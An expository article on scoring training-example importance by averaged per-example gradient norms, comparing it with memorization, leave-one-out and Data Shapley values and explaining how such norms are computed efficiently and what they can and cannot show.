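# Average gradient norms as a cheap score of training-example importance, and what they miss

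## What does it mean for a training example to be important?

The averaged gradient-norm score ranks the examples in a neural network's training set. It is based on each example's gradient, a list of numbers that training already uses and that specifies how the network should change to fit that example better. The longer this list is as a vector, the bigger the change. The score is the average of that length over the course of training. Engineers mostly want such a ranking so that they can drop the lowest-ranked examples and train on less data. But "important" has at least four meanings in this literature, and the score is directly relevant to only one of them.

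### Training, one step at a time

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, often millions of them, called weights. A training example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as "cat". The network turns the input into a prediction. A loss function then compares the prediction with the label and returns a single number, which is close to zero for a good prediction and large for a bad one. Training changes the weights to reduce the average loss over the training set.

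The direction of change comes from the gradient, the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to every weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that one weight grew slightly, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. Computing the exact gradient takes a pass over the whole training set for every single step. Stochastic gradient descent avoids this by drawing a small random group of examples, a minibatch, and using the average gradient of that group:

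new weights = old weights − η · (1/b) · [g(1) + g(2) + … + g(b)]

Here b is the number of examples in the minibatch, η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and g(s) is the per-example gradient, the vector of derivatives of example s's loss at the current weights. One pass through the training set is an epoch. In a small case from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, 1,000 examples in batches of 50 make 20 updates per epoch. Real runs are much longer. The chapter *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent* in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* cites a run on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs, that took 90 epochs and 450,000 updates.

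A per-example gradient has a direction (which weights should rise or fall, and in what proportion) and a length. The gradient norm is the length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For a network with two weights, the gradients (3, −4) and (−3, 4) both have norm 5, even though they push the weights in opposite directions.

### The score

Bothe, Saffar and colleagues (2025), in *Through the telecom lens*, wrote the score down in its plainest form while looking for ways to train telecom forecasting models on less data. They recorded the gradient norm of every example s in every epoch e and averaged over the E epochs of the run:

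I(s) = (1/E) · Σ ‖gₑ(s)‖, summed over e = 1, …, E

They then sorted the examples in descending order of I(s), kept the top p per cent and trained a new model on only those. Suppose one example has gradient norms of 4, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 over four epochs, and another has a norm of 2 in all four. Their scores are 1.5 and 2, so the example with the steady, moderate norm ranks above the one whose norm started high and then fell.

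Before this formula, *Are All Training Examples Created Equal?* (2018) had already charted the gradient magnitudes of 512 handwritten digits over 50 epochs and used gradient magnitude to choose training subsets. The best-known related score is GraNd, which Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021) defined in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* as an example's expected gradient norm at one chosen point in training, estimated by averaging over several runs with different random starting weights. Bothe and colleagues instead average over time within a single run. Both groups call the highest-scoring examples important, and Paul and colleagues write of "important and difficult examples" as if the two adjectives went together.

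### Four meanings of "important"

One sense of "important" is hard to learn, meaning that the model gets the example wrong for a long time, or badly, during training. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026), a study of vision models in scientific domains, measures hardness by, among other things, average accuracy on the example over training and the number of times the model's answer flips from right to wrong. It also uses EL2N, the length of the difference between the predicted class probabilities and the correct label, which it describes as "a proxy for gradient magnitude". The paper therefore uses a close relative of the gradient norm to measure hardness, without claiming that it measures an example's value.

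An example can be important because it is able to move the weights, which is what the gradient norm measures by construction, at least for one step. *BERT on a Data Diet* (2022), which applied GraNd to language classifiers, states the assumption behind this use of the norm, that an example's expected impact on the weights denotes its importance. Difficult examples usually have a large impact, but not always. *Biased Importance Sampling for Deep Neural Network Training* (2017) compared losses with exact gradient norms over the first 20,000 samples of training and found that high-norm samples also had high loss. But on a corpus of English text, some samples had high loss and almost no gradient. The network there used an activation function that goes flat at its extremes, so a wrong answer could produce a very small gradient.

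A strong push on the weights at many separate steps also differs from a lasting effect on the finished network. Statisticians measure the lasting effect with Cook's distance. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) defines it for this setting as the final weights minus the final weights after retraining without the example.

*Needed for its own label.* Some examples the model would get right even if they had never been in the training set, because similar examples cover them. Others it gets right only because it trained on them. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measure this with the memorization score. For example i in training set D,

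mem(i) = P(correct on i, after training on D) − P(correct on i, after training on D without i)

where "correct" means that the prediction matches the label i carries, right or wrong, and the probability is over the randomness of training, such as the initial weights. A score near 1 means that the model has learned the label by rote.

*Helpful on held-out data.* This is the sense most people have in mind when they ask which data are worth keeping. Held-out data are examples that play no part in training and serve to measure how well the model does on new cases. An example's contribution is the signed effect that its presence in the training set has on that performance. Write V(S) for the held-out performance, say accuracy, of a model trained on the set S. The leave-one-out effect is then

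LOO(i) = V(D) − V(D without i)

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, objected that this looks at an example in only one company, that of the entire remaining set. They borrowed the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its players. For a training set of n examples, the Data Shapley value is

φ(i) = (1/n) · Σ [V(S with i) − V(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

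The sum runs over every subset S of the other examples, and C(n−1, |S|) counts the subsets of the same size as S. The value of example i is therefore the gain from adding it, averaged over all subsets of a given size and then over sizes. Ghorbani and Zou derived the formula, up to a constant factor, from three conditions. An example that never changes performance must get zero, two examples with identical effects must get equal values, and if the performance score is a sum of several scores, an example's value must be the sum of its values under each score.

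Sign conventions differ between papers. In both formulas above, a positive number means that the example helps. If V is a loss, where lower is better, keeping this convention requires reversing the subtraction to loss without the example minus loss with it, as Hammoudeh and Lowd do. Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation*, use loss with the example minus loss without it, which makes helpful examples negative. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, report the change that removal causes, so an example that supports the measured behaviour also gets a negative value. From here on, a positive contribution means that the example helps.

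### Four photographs

An invented dataset shows how much these meanings can differ. The training set has twenty photographs of ordinary tabby cats, one of a hairless sphynx, two copies of the same photograph of a cat with curled ears, one underexposed photograph of a dog mislabelled "cat", and plenty of correctly labelled dogs. The held-out set has 100 photographs: 40 tabbies, 4 sphynxes, 6 curled-ear cats and 50 dogs. Two of those dogs look like the mislabelled one.

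Suppose the finished model follows a crude rule, outputting "cat" for any photograph that resembles a training photograph labelled "cat" and "dog" for everything else. Trained on the full set, it gets 98 of the 100 right. The last three columns of the table follow exactly from this rule, and the two contribution columns are in percentage points of accuracy. The difficulty and gradient figures are assumed values for a run of ten epochs.

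| Training photograph | Epochs misclassified | Averaged gradient norm | Memorization score | Leave-one-out effect | Data Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat (one of 20 tabbies) | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Rare cat (the sphynx) | 5 | 2.4 | 1 | +4 | +4 |
| Duplicate (one of two copies) | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| Mislabelled dog | 8 | 2.0 | 1 | −2 | −2 |

The mislabelled dog is the hardest to learn because everything else in the set is evidence against its label. It ranks second rather than first on gradient norm only because the photograph is dark. The gradient of a first-layer weight is an error signal multiplied by the input pixel, so dark pixels make it small. The dog and the sphynx tie on memorization because the model needs each of them in the training set to reproduce its label, and the memorization score doesn't depend on whether that label is correct. They are at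 opposite ends on contribution, because training on the sphynx lets the model classify four more held-out photographs correctly, while training on the dog makes it get two more wrong. Keeping the two photographs with the highest gradient norms would therefore keep both the most helpful of the four and the only harmful one. The gradient norm can't mark an example as harmful because it is never negative.

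Feldman and Zhang found the same mixture in real data. The ImageNet photographs with high memorization scores included atypical examples, outliers and mislabelled ones. These examples were still useful as a group. About 32 per cent of the training set had an estimated score of at least 0.3, and removing all of these examples lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for a random set of the same size.

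The tabby and the duplicate illustrate a different problem. Deleting any one tabby leaves accuracy at 98, so its leave-one-out effect is zero, and the same is true of either copy of the curled-ear cat. Yet deleting all twenty tabbies would lower accuracy by 40 points, and deleting both copies would lower it by 6. The Shapley value divides these losses equally within each group, giving each tabby 40/20 = 2 points and each copy 6/2 = 3. Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, prove this in general for a model in which examples fall into groups of interchangeable members and any one member is enough to cover its group. In a group with more than one member, each example has a leave-one-out effect of exactly zero, while its Shapley value is the group's value divided by its size. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) shows the same pattern in a small neural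 network trained on clustered toy data, where only the point that forms a cluster by itself has a non-zero leave-one-out effect, and points in larger clusters have smaller Shapley values.

The duplicate has no single true value, because it is worth nothing if its twin stays and six points if its twin goes. Ghorbani and Zou accept this dependence and add that an example's value also changes with the learning algorithm and the performance measure. Li and colleagues tested how much such choices matter using logistic regression, a model simple enough for exact computation, on small pictures of clothing. Ranking examples by the effect of removing them gave a different order from ranking them by the effect of giving them extra weight. Two valuation methods can therefore disagree even when both are calculated correctly.

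### Counting the training runs

The direct way to measure an example's contribution is to train the model with and without it. Measuring this leave-one-out effect for every example takes n + 1 runs, one on the full set and one more for each example left out. A dataset of 50,000 examples, modest by current standards, needs 50,001 runs. Even that is too few, because two runs on identical data produce different models when they start from different random weights, and this variation can easily hide the effect of one example. Feldman and Zhang estimate that measuring memorization scores to within a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² runs per example. For σ = 0.1, that is 100 runs for each of 50,000 examples, or five million. On ImageNet, retraining just once per photograph, at 450,000 updates a run, would take 576 billion updates.

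The exact Data Shapley value is impractical to compute because it can require training a model on every subset of the training set, up to 2ⁿ of them. Twenty examples have more than a million subsets, and for 50,000 examples the number of subsets has 15,052 digits. Ghorbani and Zou therefore estimate the value by adding examples one at a time in random orders. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, this usually takes around n orders of up to n trainings each, or up to about 2.5 billion trainings for 50,000 examples.

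Feldman and Zhang found a way to estimate the memorization score with much less computation. They trained a few thousand models, each on a random 70 per cent of the data, and for every example compared the models trained with it to those trained without it, so each run gave information about all the examples. This estimates a slightly different quantity, the average effect within random subsets. It took 2,000 training runs for ImageNet and 4,000 for CIFAR-100, a set of 50,000 small training pictures in 100 classes. The averaged gradient-norm score needs one run, and Goodfellow (2015), in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations*, had already shown how to compute the norm efficiently for every example in a minibatch.

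## How is the score computed during training, and what does it cost?

A training step uses every example's gradient, but the software produces only their sum. Computing each gradient separately is slow. Goodfellow's method instead calculates each example's gradient norm from numbers the step already produced, and later work extends it to language and image models.

### Why the individual gradients disappear

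A training step starts with a forward pass, in which the network computes its predictions layer by layer and then their loss. The backward pass, or backpropagation, then applies the chain rule from the last layer to the first. At each layer, it computes an error signal, the derivative of the loss with respect to that layer's outputs, and combines it with the layer's inputs to get the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's weights.

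A linear layer multiplies an input vector a by a weight matrix W. For an example with input a and error signal d, the gradient with respect to W is a matrix whose entry in row k and column l is dₖ·aₗ. The optimiser needs only the sum of these matrices over the minibatch. The software computes that sum with a single matrix multiplication, which adds the examples' contributions as it goes, so it never stores the separate matrices in memory.

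One remedy is to run the backward pass once per example, with a minibatch of one. Goodfellow estimates that this only doubles the arithmetic, but the slowdown is much larger in practice because graphics processors get their speed from handling many examples in one operation. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) needed a related per-example quantity while training GPT-2, a small language model. They found the direct approach more than 30 times slower than one built on Goodfellow's idea.

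Another remedy is to keep every example's gradient in memory, but each gradient has as many entries as the model has weights. According to Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, the gradients for ten examples take up about 1.5 gigabytes in GPT-2's embedding layer alone, which turns pieces of text into vectors.

### Goodfellow's shortcut

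The norm can be found without the matrix. Squaring every entry and adding up gives

‖g‖² = Σₖ Σₗ (dₖ·aₗ)² = (Σₖ dₖ²) · (Σₗ aₗ²) = ‖d‖² · ‖a‖²

so the gradient norm for the layer is the length of the input times the length of the error signal. With a = (3, 4) and d = (0.6, −0.8), the gradient matrix has the rows (1.8, 2.4) and (−2.4, −3.2). The squares of its entries are 3.24, 5.76, 5.76 and 10.24, which add up to 25, so the norm is 5. The shortcut gives 5 × 1 = 5 directly.

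Many layers also add a constant, called a bias, to each output. Goodfellow treats it as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, so a becomes (3, 4, 1) and its norm rises to √26, or about 5.1. For a whole network, the example's gradient norm is the square root of the sum of the layers' squared norms, so two layers with norms of 5 and 12 give 13.

a and d are already in memory during the backward pass. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, forming the gradient takes a million multiplications per example, while computing the lengths of a and d takes about 2,000.

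Training software usually averages the loss over the minibatch, which divides every error signal by the minibatch size. The code therefore has to multiply each norm by that size. Otherwise, smaller minibatches produce larger norms, which can distort the ranking. For example, splitting 50,000 examples into minibatches of 128 leaves 80 for the last one, and the norms of those 80 would be 1.6 times too large compared with the rest. *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (Gray, Tiwari and colleagues, 2024) includes this correction in its algorithm.

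### Text, images and normalisation layers

Goodfellow's formula assumes that a layer handles each example once. In a language model, the same layer processes every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text, and the example's gradient is the sum of the contributions from all T positions. Li, Tramèr and colleagues derived the squared norm of that sum:

‖g‖² = Σₜ Σᵤ (aₜ · aᵤ)(dₜ · dᵤ)

Here t and u both run over the positions, and each bracket holds a dot product. The formula reduces to Goodfellow's when there is only one position, but the cross terms matter when there are more. Suppose two positions have the same input (3, 4) and opposite error signals (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8). The four terms are 25, 25, −25 and −25, so the norm is zero, which is correct because the two contributions cancel. Leaving out the cross terms would give a norm of √50, or about 7.1.

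Engineers call this the ghost norm because it is computed without forming the gradient itself. For an example with T positions, it needs two tables of dot products, 2T² numbers in all, whereas the gradient of a layer with d inputs and p outputs has p·d entries. The ghost norm therefore saves memory only if 2T² is smaller than p·d. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the limit is about 707 positions, but language models often train on texts of several thousand tokens.

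For long texts, Gray and colleagues instead compute each example's gradient for one layer, measure its norm, and then add the gradients to get the sum that training needs anyway. The extra arithmetic doesn't grow with the length of the text, but the processor has to move much larger intermediate results through memory, which slows large models when the texts are short.

A convolutional layer in an image network slides a small filter across the picture. *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) showed how to compute each example's gradient for such layers from quantities that backpropagation supplies. Bu, Mao and Xu (2022), in *Scalable and Efficient Training of Large Convolutional Neural Networks with Differential Privacy*, avoided forming the gradient by treating each patch of the picture that the filter visits as a position, so the ghost norm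 applies unchanged.

The number of patches varies widely within one network. In VGG-11, an image classifier, the first layer processes 50,176 patches of a standard ImageNet photograph. Computing its ghost norm requires storing about 5 billion numbers, though the layer has only about 1,700 weights. The last convolutional layers process 196 patches and have 2.3 million weights each, so the ghost norm there requires about 30 times fewer numbers than the full gradient. Per photograph, using the ghost norm for every layer takes 5.3 billion numbers, and computing the full gradient for every layer takes 133 million. Choosing whichever method needs fewer numbers for each layer reduces the total to 3.4 million.

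Normalisation layers are easier because their gradients have only two numbers per feature, few enough to compute directly. Layer normalisation, which is standard in language models, rescales an example's activations to a common mean and spread, then multiplies each feature by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. The gradient for a scale is the sum over positions of the normalised input times the error signal, and the gradient for a shift is the sum of the error signals.

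Batch normalisation, which is common in image networks, violates an assumption behind the formulas above. It rescales each example using the mean and spread of the whole minibatch, so a change in one example's activations also changes the losses of the others. Wang and colleagues state in their derivation that they assume this doesn't happen. A separate scoring pass with the mean and spread fixed at stored values avoids the problem.

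The norm computation also needs a correction when layers share weights, as in language models that use one matrix both to embed input tokens and to score candidate output tokens. *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) notes that the usual computation adds the layers' squared norms as if the layers were independent. For a shared matrix, the correct total also includes twice the dot product of its two gradient contributions. *Delving into Differentially Private Transformer* (2024) gives a formula for this term that again avoids forming the gradient.

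### Measured overheads

Most of the techniques for computing this score come from differentially private training, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one training example. At every step, this method shortens each per-example gradient that exceeds a set length and adds random noise to the sum. It already computes every example's gradient norm, so anyone who trains this way can log the score with little extra computation. The privacy guarantee covers the trained model but not a published list of the norms.

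The available timings mostly measure private training as a whole, so they overstate the time added by logging norms. In the table, ResNet-18 is an image classifier and CIFAR-10 is a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes.

| Source | Model | Time relative to ordinary training | Work included besides the norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bu, Mao and Xu | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 2.6 (37 seconds per epoch against 14) | Shortening the gradients, with a second backward pass |
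| Bu, Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 | 1.2 | Shortening the gradients and adding noise |
| Gray and colleagues, all layers | Language model with 1.3 billion weights | About 1.4 | None |
| Gray and colleagues, normalisation layers only | Same model | About 1.0 | None |

Logging gradient norms doesn't need the second backward pass, which accounts for most of the extra arithmetic in Bu, Mao and Xu's method. Bu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimization on Large Model at Small Cost*, removed that pass by saving the error signals from the first one. They estimated from operation counts that private training of GPT-2 would take 3 per cent longer than ordinary training. It took about 20 per cent longer, and they attributed the difference mainly to the software that intercepts the intermediate values. Memory use rose by less than 1 per cent in both studies.

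The 1.4 in the table comes from comparing Gray and colleagues' two runs, which used 40 and 57 per cent of the hardware's peak computing speed. Their code for normalisation layers measures the gradient norms during the ordinary backward pass and adds practically no time. They wanted the norms for choosing minibatch sizes, and for that purpose the normalisation layers represented the whole network well. That doesn't show that ranking individual examples by these layers' norms would give the same order as using the whole network's.

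Measuring less often also saves time. *Spectral Reach* (2026), a study of how language models improve with scale, estimates per-example norms with random vectors, which requires many extra passes. It measures only 1,000 training steps, in 20 windows of 50, which keeps the estimated overhead to 22 per cent. This works for tracking a model's overall behaviour, but ranking examples requires measuring every one. With minibatches of 128, a window of 50 steps covers at most 6,400 examples.

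### From GraNd to EL2N

For a classifier, there is a cheaper option that needs no backward pass. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the labelled class. Its derivative with respect to the logits is p − y, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. By Goodfellow's formula, the gradient norm of the last layer's weight matrix is then

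‖h‖ · ‖p − y‖

where h is the last layer's input. A forward pass supplies all of this.

EL2N drops ‖h‖ as well. Paul and colleagues define it alongside GraNd as

GraNd(s) = E‖g(s)‖
EL2N(s) = E‖p(s) − y(s)‖

with both measured at the same point in training and E standing for the average over runs. Suppose a model gives three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the first class is the label, the error vector is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and its length is 0.37. If the third is the label, the vector is (0.7, 0.2, −0.9) and its length is 1.16. The length can't exceed √2, or about 1.41, which it reaches when the model is certain of a wrong class.

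The link between the two scores comes from splitting the gradient. Write ψₖ for the gradient of the k-th logit with respect to all the weights. By the chain rule,

g = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) · ψₖ

and therefore

‖g‖² = Σₖ Σₗ (pₖ − yₖ)(pₗ − yₗ)(ψₖ · ψₗ)

If the logit gradients for different classes are orthogonal, their dot products are zero and only the terms with k = l remain. If the gradients also all have the same length c, the right-hand side becomes c²·‖p − y‖², so the gradient norm is c times the length of the error vector. If c is also the same for every example and every run, GraNd and EL2N rank the examples identically.

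The derivation requires cross-entropy loss, nearly orthogonal logit gradients, and logit gradients of similar length across classes and examples. The logit gradients are exactly orthogonal in the last layer, because each logit has its own row of weights, but orthogonality across the whole network has to be tested empirically. Paul and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which the average logit gradients of different classes were nearly orthogonal throughout training, and their own experiments suggest that the approximation becomes accurate after a few epochs.

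The assumption of similar length across examples is the one most likely to fail for unusual inputs. In the invented dataset, the mislabelled dog had a smaller gradient norm because its photograph was dark. EL2N has no such reduction because it depends only on the prediction and the label. It is a purer measure of error than the gradient norm, but it leaves out how strongly that error affects the weights.

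EL2N in this form applies only to classification. For a model that forecasts a single number and is trained with squared error, the counterpart would be the absolute error of the forecast, under the same assumption about the length of the output's gradient.

### When to measure

The averaged score of Bothe and colleagues needs one gradient norm per example per epoch. The simplest way to collect these is to log each norm when its example comes up in training. The examples are then measured at different weights, since those in the last minibatch of an epoch are measured after the network has trained on all the others. The difference is greatest in the first epochs, when the network changes fastest, and reshuffling the examples every epoch partly averages it out. The logged norm also depends on which version of the example is used in training. Paul and colleagues, like most people who train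 image classifiers, shift and mirror the pictures at random, so the logged norm is for the altered picture.

The alternative is to save checkpoints of the weights and score the whole training set at each one, so that every example is scored on the same network, in the same form. Bu, Wang and colleagues calculate that the forward pass, the error signals and the weight gradients each take about a third of a training step's arithmetic. A scoring pass can skip the weight gradients wherever the ghost norm takes little compute, so it needs roughly two-thirds of the arithmetic of a training epoch, while EL2N needs one-third. Scoring gradient norms at ten checkpoints in a 200-epoch run would add about 3 per cent to the run's arithmetic.

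*Sample-Adaptive Zeroth-Order Post-Training* (2026) scored examples this way while adapting RoBERTa-large, a language model, to new tasks. It computed exact gradient norms at the start, after 10,000 updates and after 30,000. On all six tasks, the 10 per cent of examples with the largest norms at each checkpoint made up a growing share of the total norm. The top examples therefore stand out more at a late checkpoint than at an early one, so a score computed from a few checkpoints depends on which checkpoints are used.

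### What to average over

Averaging over runs, as GraNd does, reduces noise peculiar to each run, which averaging over the epochs of one run can't do. Suppose an example's norm is the sum of a stable part, a part peculiar to the run with variance A, and a part that changes independently from epoch to epoch with variance B. An average over E epochs of one run has a noise variance of A + B/E, while an average over R runs, each measured once, has (A + B)/R. If A and B are both 1, 200 epochs of one run leave a variance of about 1, and ten runs leave 0.2.

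Paul and colleagues found this run-specific part to be large. At initialisation, GraNd scores from a single run had a rank correlation of about 0.75 with the average over ten runs (1 would mean the same order). Training on the highest-scoring half of CIFAR-10 also worked much better when the scores were averaged over ten runs. They report that 10 to 20 runs are enough. They tested scores from a single moment, so their results don't show how noisy an average over a whole run is. That average also reflects how long an example keeps producing large gradients, which a score from a single moment can't.

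Averaging over runs takes less compute than it seems to. Paul and colleagues often average EL2N scores from epoch 20 of ten runs, which takes 200 epochs in total, the same as one full training run. They also averaged scores from nine runs with different learning rates and weight decays (a setting that shrinks the weights during training). Engineers already do runs like these to find good settings. The averaged scores worked as well for pruning as scores from nine runs with the best settings.

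Squaring the norms before averaging can reverse a ranking, because it gives more weight to short bursts of large norms. In the earlier comparison, the example with norms of 4, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 ranked below the one with a steady norm of 2, but its average squared norm is higher, at 4.375 against 4. The layer-by-layer formulas produce squared norms, so forgetting to take the square root before averaging gives a different score. A squared norm is also the dot product of a gradient with itself, which some influence methods use.

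The weights of the epochs matter just as much. Equal weights ignore the learning rate, although the same gradient moves the network less when the learning rate is low. Paul and colleagues' training runs start with a learning rate of 0.1 and divide it by five after epochs 60, 120 and 160. With equal weights, the first 60 of the 200 epochs get 30 per cent of the total weight and the last 40 get 20 per cent. Weighting by the learning rate changes these shares to 81 and 0.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues weight by the learning rate because their method adds up the estimated change in loss at each step. Their derivation is for plain stochastic gradient descent and doesn't carry over directly to Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales the gradient before using it.

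Gradients can also grow late in training for reasons unrelated to any particular example. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) documents this for minibatch gradients in a language model with 120 million weights and in an ImageNet classifier. In the language model, a corrected optimiser removed most of the rise and also stopped the weights from shrinking rapidly. When a normalisation layer follows the weights, halving them leaves the output unchanged but doubles the gradient. A factor common to all examples doesn't change their ranking within an epoch, but it makes that epoch count for more in an equal-weight average, possibly when the learning rate is close to zero. Dividing each epoch's norms by their mean would remove the common factor.

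### The run that comes first

Logging norms adds a few per cent of overhead to a training run that would happen anyway. Data pruning needs that full run first, because the averaged score isn't available until the model has trained on all the data. On a dataset of internet traffic in Milan, Bothe and colleagues report carbon emissions of 2.11 milligrams for the model trained on the full dataset and 1.30 for the model trained on the selection, which is 38 per cent less. The second figure can't include the scoring run, which is itself a full training run. With that run included, the total is 3.41 milligrams, 62 per cent more than training once on everything.

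The right share of data to keep isn't known in advance either. Bothe and colleagues tried every multiple of 10 from 10 to 90 per cent, which together took as much training as 4.5 full runs. Although they write that their approach needs neither retraining nor labels, they retrain on each selection, and their formula uses the gradient of the loss, which compares the prediction with a known target. In forecasting, the target is the next measurement, but where people have to label the data by hand, the score can't save any of that work because it needs the labels first.

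The scoring run reduces total computation if enough later runs use the smaller set. If a run's computation is proportional to the amount of data and each later run uses a fraction p of it, the total, including the scoring run, is lower than that of using all the data after more than 1/(1 − p) later runs. Keeping 70 per cent of the data gives a net saving from the fourth later run, and keeping 90 per cent from the eleventh. If someone needs the model trained on all the data anyway, every later run is a saving. But this assumes that fewer examples mean fewer updates. Paul and colleagues used the same number of updates for pruned and full datasets to make the comparison fair, so their pruned runs needed less data but no less computation.

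## Why might a large gradient mean an important example?

The gradient norm measures how strongly a training example changes the model's weights. Whether that change matters depends on how it affects the model's losses. One equation relates the two, and it shows that the norm sets an upper bound on an example's effect on the loss of other examples and helps determine its effect on its own loss. A separate argument, from the theory of random sampling, relates the norm to training speed.

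### One step on one example

Take a training example s and a held-out example v. A training step on s alone changes the weights by −η·g(s). The gradient of v's loss, g(v), gives the rate at which that loss changes with each weight. For a small step, then,

fall in v's loss ≈ η · g(s)·g(v)

where the last part is the dot product of the two gradients. It is positive when they point in broadly the same direction, so that the step on s also helps v, and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions.

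Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, built an influence method called TracIn on this equation. They add up the estimated falls over every step t at which training uses s:

TracIn(s, v) = Σₜ ηₜ · gₜ(s)·gₜ(v)

Each update averages the gradients of the b examples in a minibatch, so each example gets 1/b of its dot product. Training examples with a positive total are called proponents of v, and those with a negative total are called opponents.

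If each training step used only one example, we could credit that step's fall in v's loss to that example, and the credits would add up to exactly the total fall over training. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that training this way would be far too slow. The approximation also works with minibatches, because the dot product of a minibatch's gradient with g(v) splits into one term per example. Garima and colleagues checked the approximation on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. For 100 test images, the estimated and actual changes in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978.

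The full sum requires gradients from every training step, so the practical version uses a few saved checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that this may make the estimates less accurate. In the digit experiment, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full sum better than the last checkpoint did, because the gradients are small by the end.

### A ceiling on the effect

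A dot product equals the product of the two lengths times the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The cosine lies between −1 and 1, which gives the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

|η · g(s)·g(v)| ≤ η · ‖g(v)‖ · ‖g(s)‖

This is the core of Lemma 2.2 in the paper by Paul and colleagues, the theoretical case for GraNd. They treat training as continuous and write Δ(v, S) for the rate at which v's loss falls when the model trains on the set S. That rate is a sum with one term per training example. Removing s while keeping the weights where they are deletes only its own term, so

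|Δ(v, S) − Δ(v, S without s)| ≤ c · ‖g(s)‖, with c = η · ‖g(v)‖

The constant c depends on the held-out example but not on s. Ranking the training examples by this ceiling at any given moment therefore gives the same order for every v, which is the order of their gradient norms. The actual effects have no common order, because a training example can help one held-out example and harm another.

The lemma shows only that an example with a small norm can't have much effect on any other example at that moment. An example with a large norm may or may not have a large effect. Paul and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that examples with large scores may have gradients that cancel out and contribute little. The lemma is therefore a better reason to discard low-scoring examples than to value high-scoring ones. Even the case for discarding is weaker than it looks, because the lemma is about removing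 one example, while data pruning removes thousands. A thousand gradients of norm 0.1 that all point in the same direction add up to a norm of 100, the same as ten aligned gradients of norm 10.

The lemma also fits GraNd, which uses a single moment, better than it fits a score averaged over training. Adding up the ceilings over a run gives

Σₜ ηₜ · ‖gₜ(v)‖ · ‖gₜ(s)‖

An equal-weight average of s's gradient norms is proportional to this sum only if the learning rate times the held-out gradient norm stays constant. Both factors usually fall during training, so the ceiling would give early epochs more weight than the averaged score does.

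Paul and colleagues write that extending the analysis to many steps is complicated because the logit gradients change as the network trains. They consider a simplified model with a single output, whose logit gradient ψ(s) stays fixed for each example s. The example's gradient is then (pₜ − y)·ψ(s). Because the label y is 0 or 1 and the probability pₜ lies between them, the error pₜ − y never changes sign, so all the weight updates from s point the same way and their lengths add up. At a constant learning rate η, with one example per step, the updates from s over E epochs move the weights by exactly η·E times its averaged gradient-norm score. This is the most favourable case for the score. In a real network, the updates change direction from epoch to epoch, and the same product is only an upper limit on the distance.

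*Are All Training Examples Created Equal?* had earlier arrived at the gradient norm from a different upper bound. The sum of a minibatch's gradients can't be longer than the sum of their lengths, so the paper selected the examples with the longest gradients. It accepted that some of these would be unimportant, because missing an important example is worse. It also argued that the bound is unlikely to be very loose, because gradients with millions of entries tend to be nearly orthogonal. But the sum of 128 orthogonal gradients of length 1 has length √128, or about 11, which is far below the bound of 128. In the paper's plots of ImageNet minibatches, the length of the summed gradient and the bound rise together, which supports ranking minibatches by the bound but is little evidence about single examples.

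Orthogonality is also a problem for the wider argument. The dot product of two orthogonal gradients is zero, so to first order, a step on one example doesn't change the loss on the other. If all training gradients were orthogonal to all held-out gradients, no training example would help with new cases, however large its gradient norm.

### An example's effect on itself

The other way to get from the dot product to the norm is to let v be the training example itself. The dot product is then the squared norm, so a small step on s lowers its own loss by about η·‖g(s)‖². Over a whole run,

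TracIn(s, s) = Σₜ ηₜ · ‖gₜ(s)‖²

This is the self-influence of s. It can be computed directly from logged norms, without a held-out set. It estimates an actual effect, whereas the lemma gives an upper bound. Unlike the averaged score, it squares the norms and weights them by the learning rate, so the two can rank examples differently.

Self-influence also shows why rare examples tend to have large gradients. In the invented cats-and-dogs example, a two-class model that starts by giving both classes a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on every photograph. If each training photograph affects only photographs that look like it, training on any one of the twenty tabbies lowers the loss on all twenty, so each accounts for only a twentieth of the fall in its own loss, or about 0.03. No other photograph lowers the loss on the sphynx, so the whole fall of 0.69 has to come from training on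 the sphynx itself.

This brings self-influence close to the memorization score, but the two differ. Each copy of the curled-ear cat accounts for half the fall in its own loss, about 0.35, but its memorization score is zero because the model would have learned the cat from the other copy alone. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) accept in *SoK*, a survey of memorization research, that large gradient norms usually go with difficult examples, but they reject the norm as a direct proxy for memorization.

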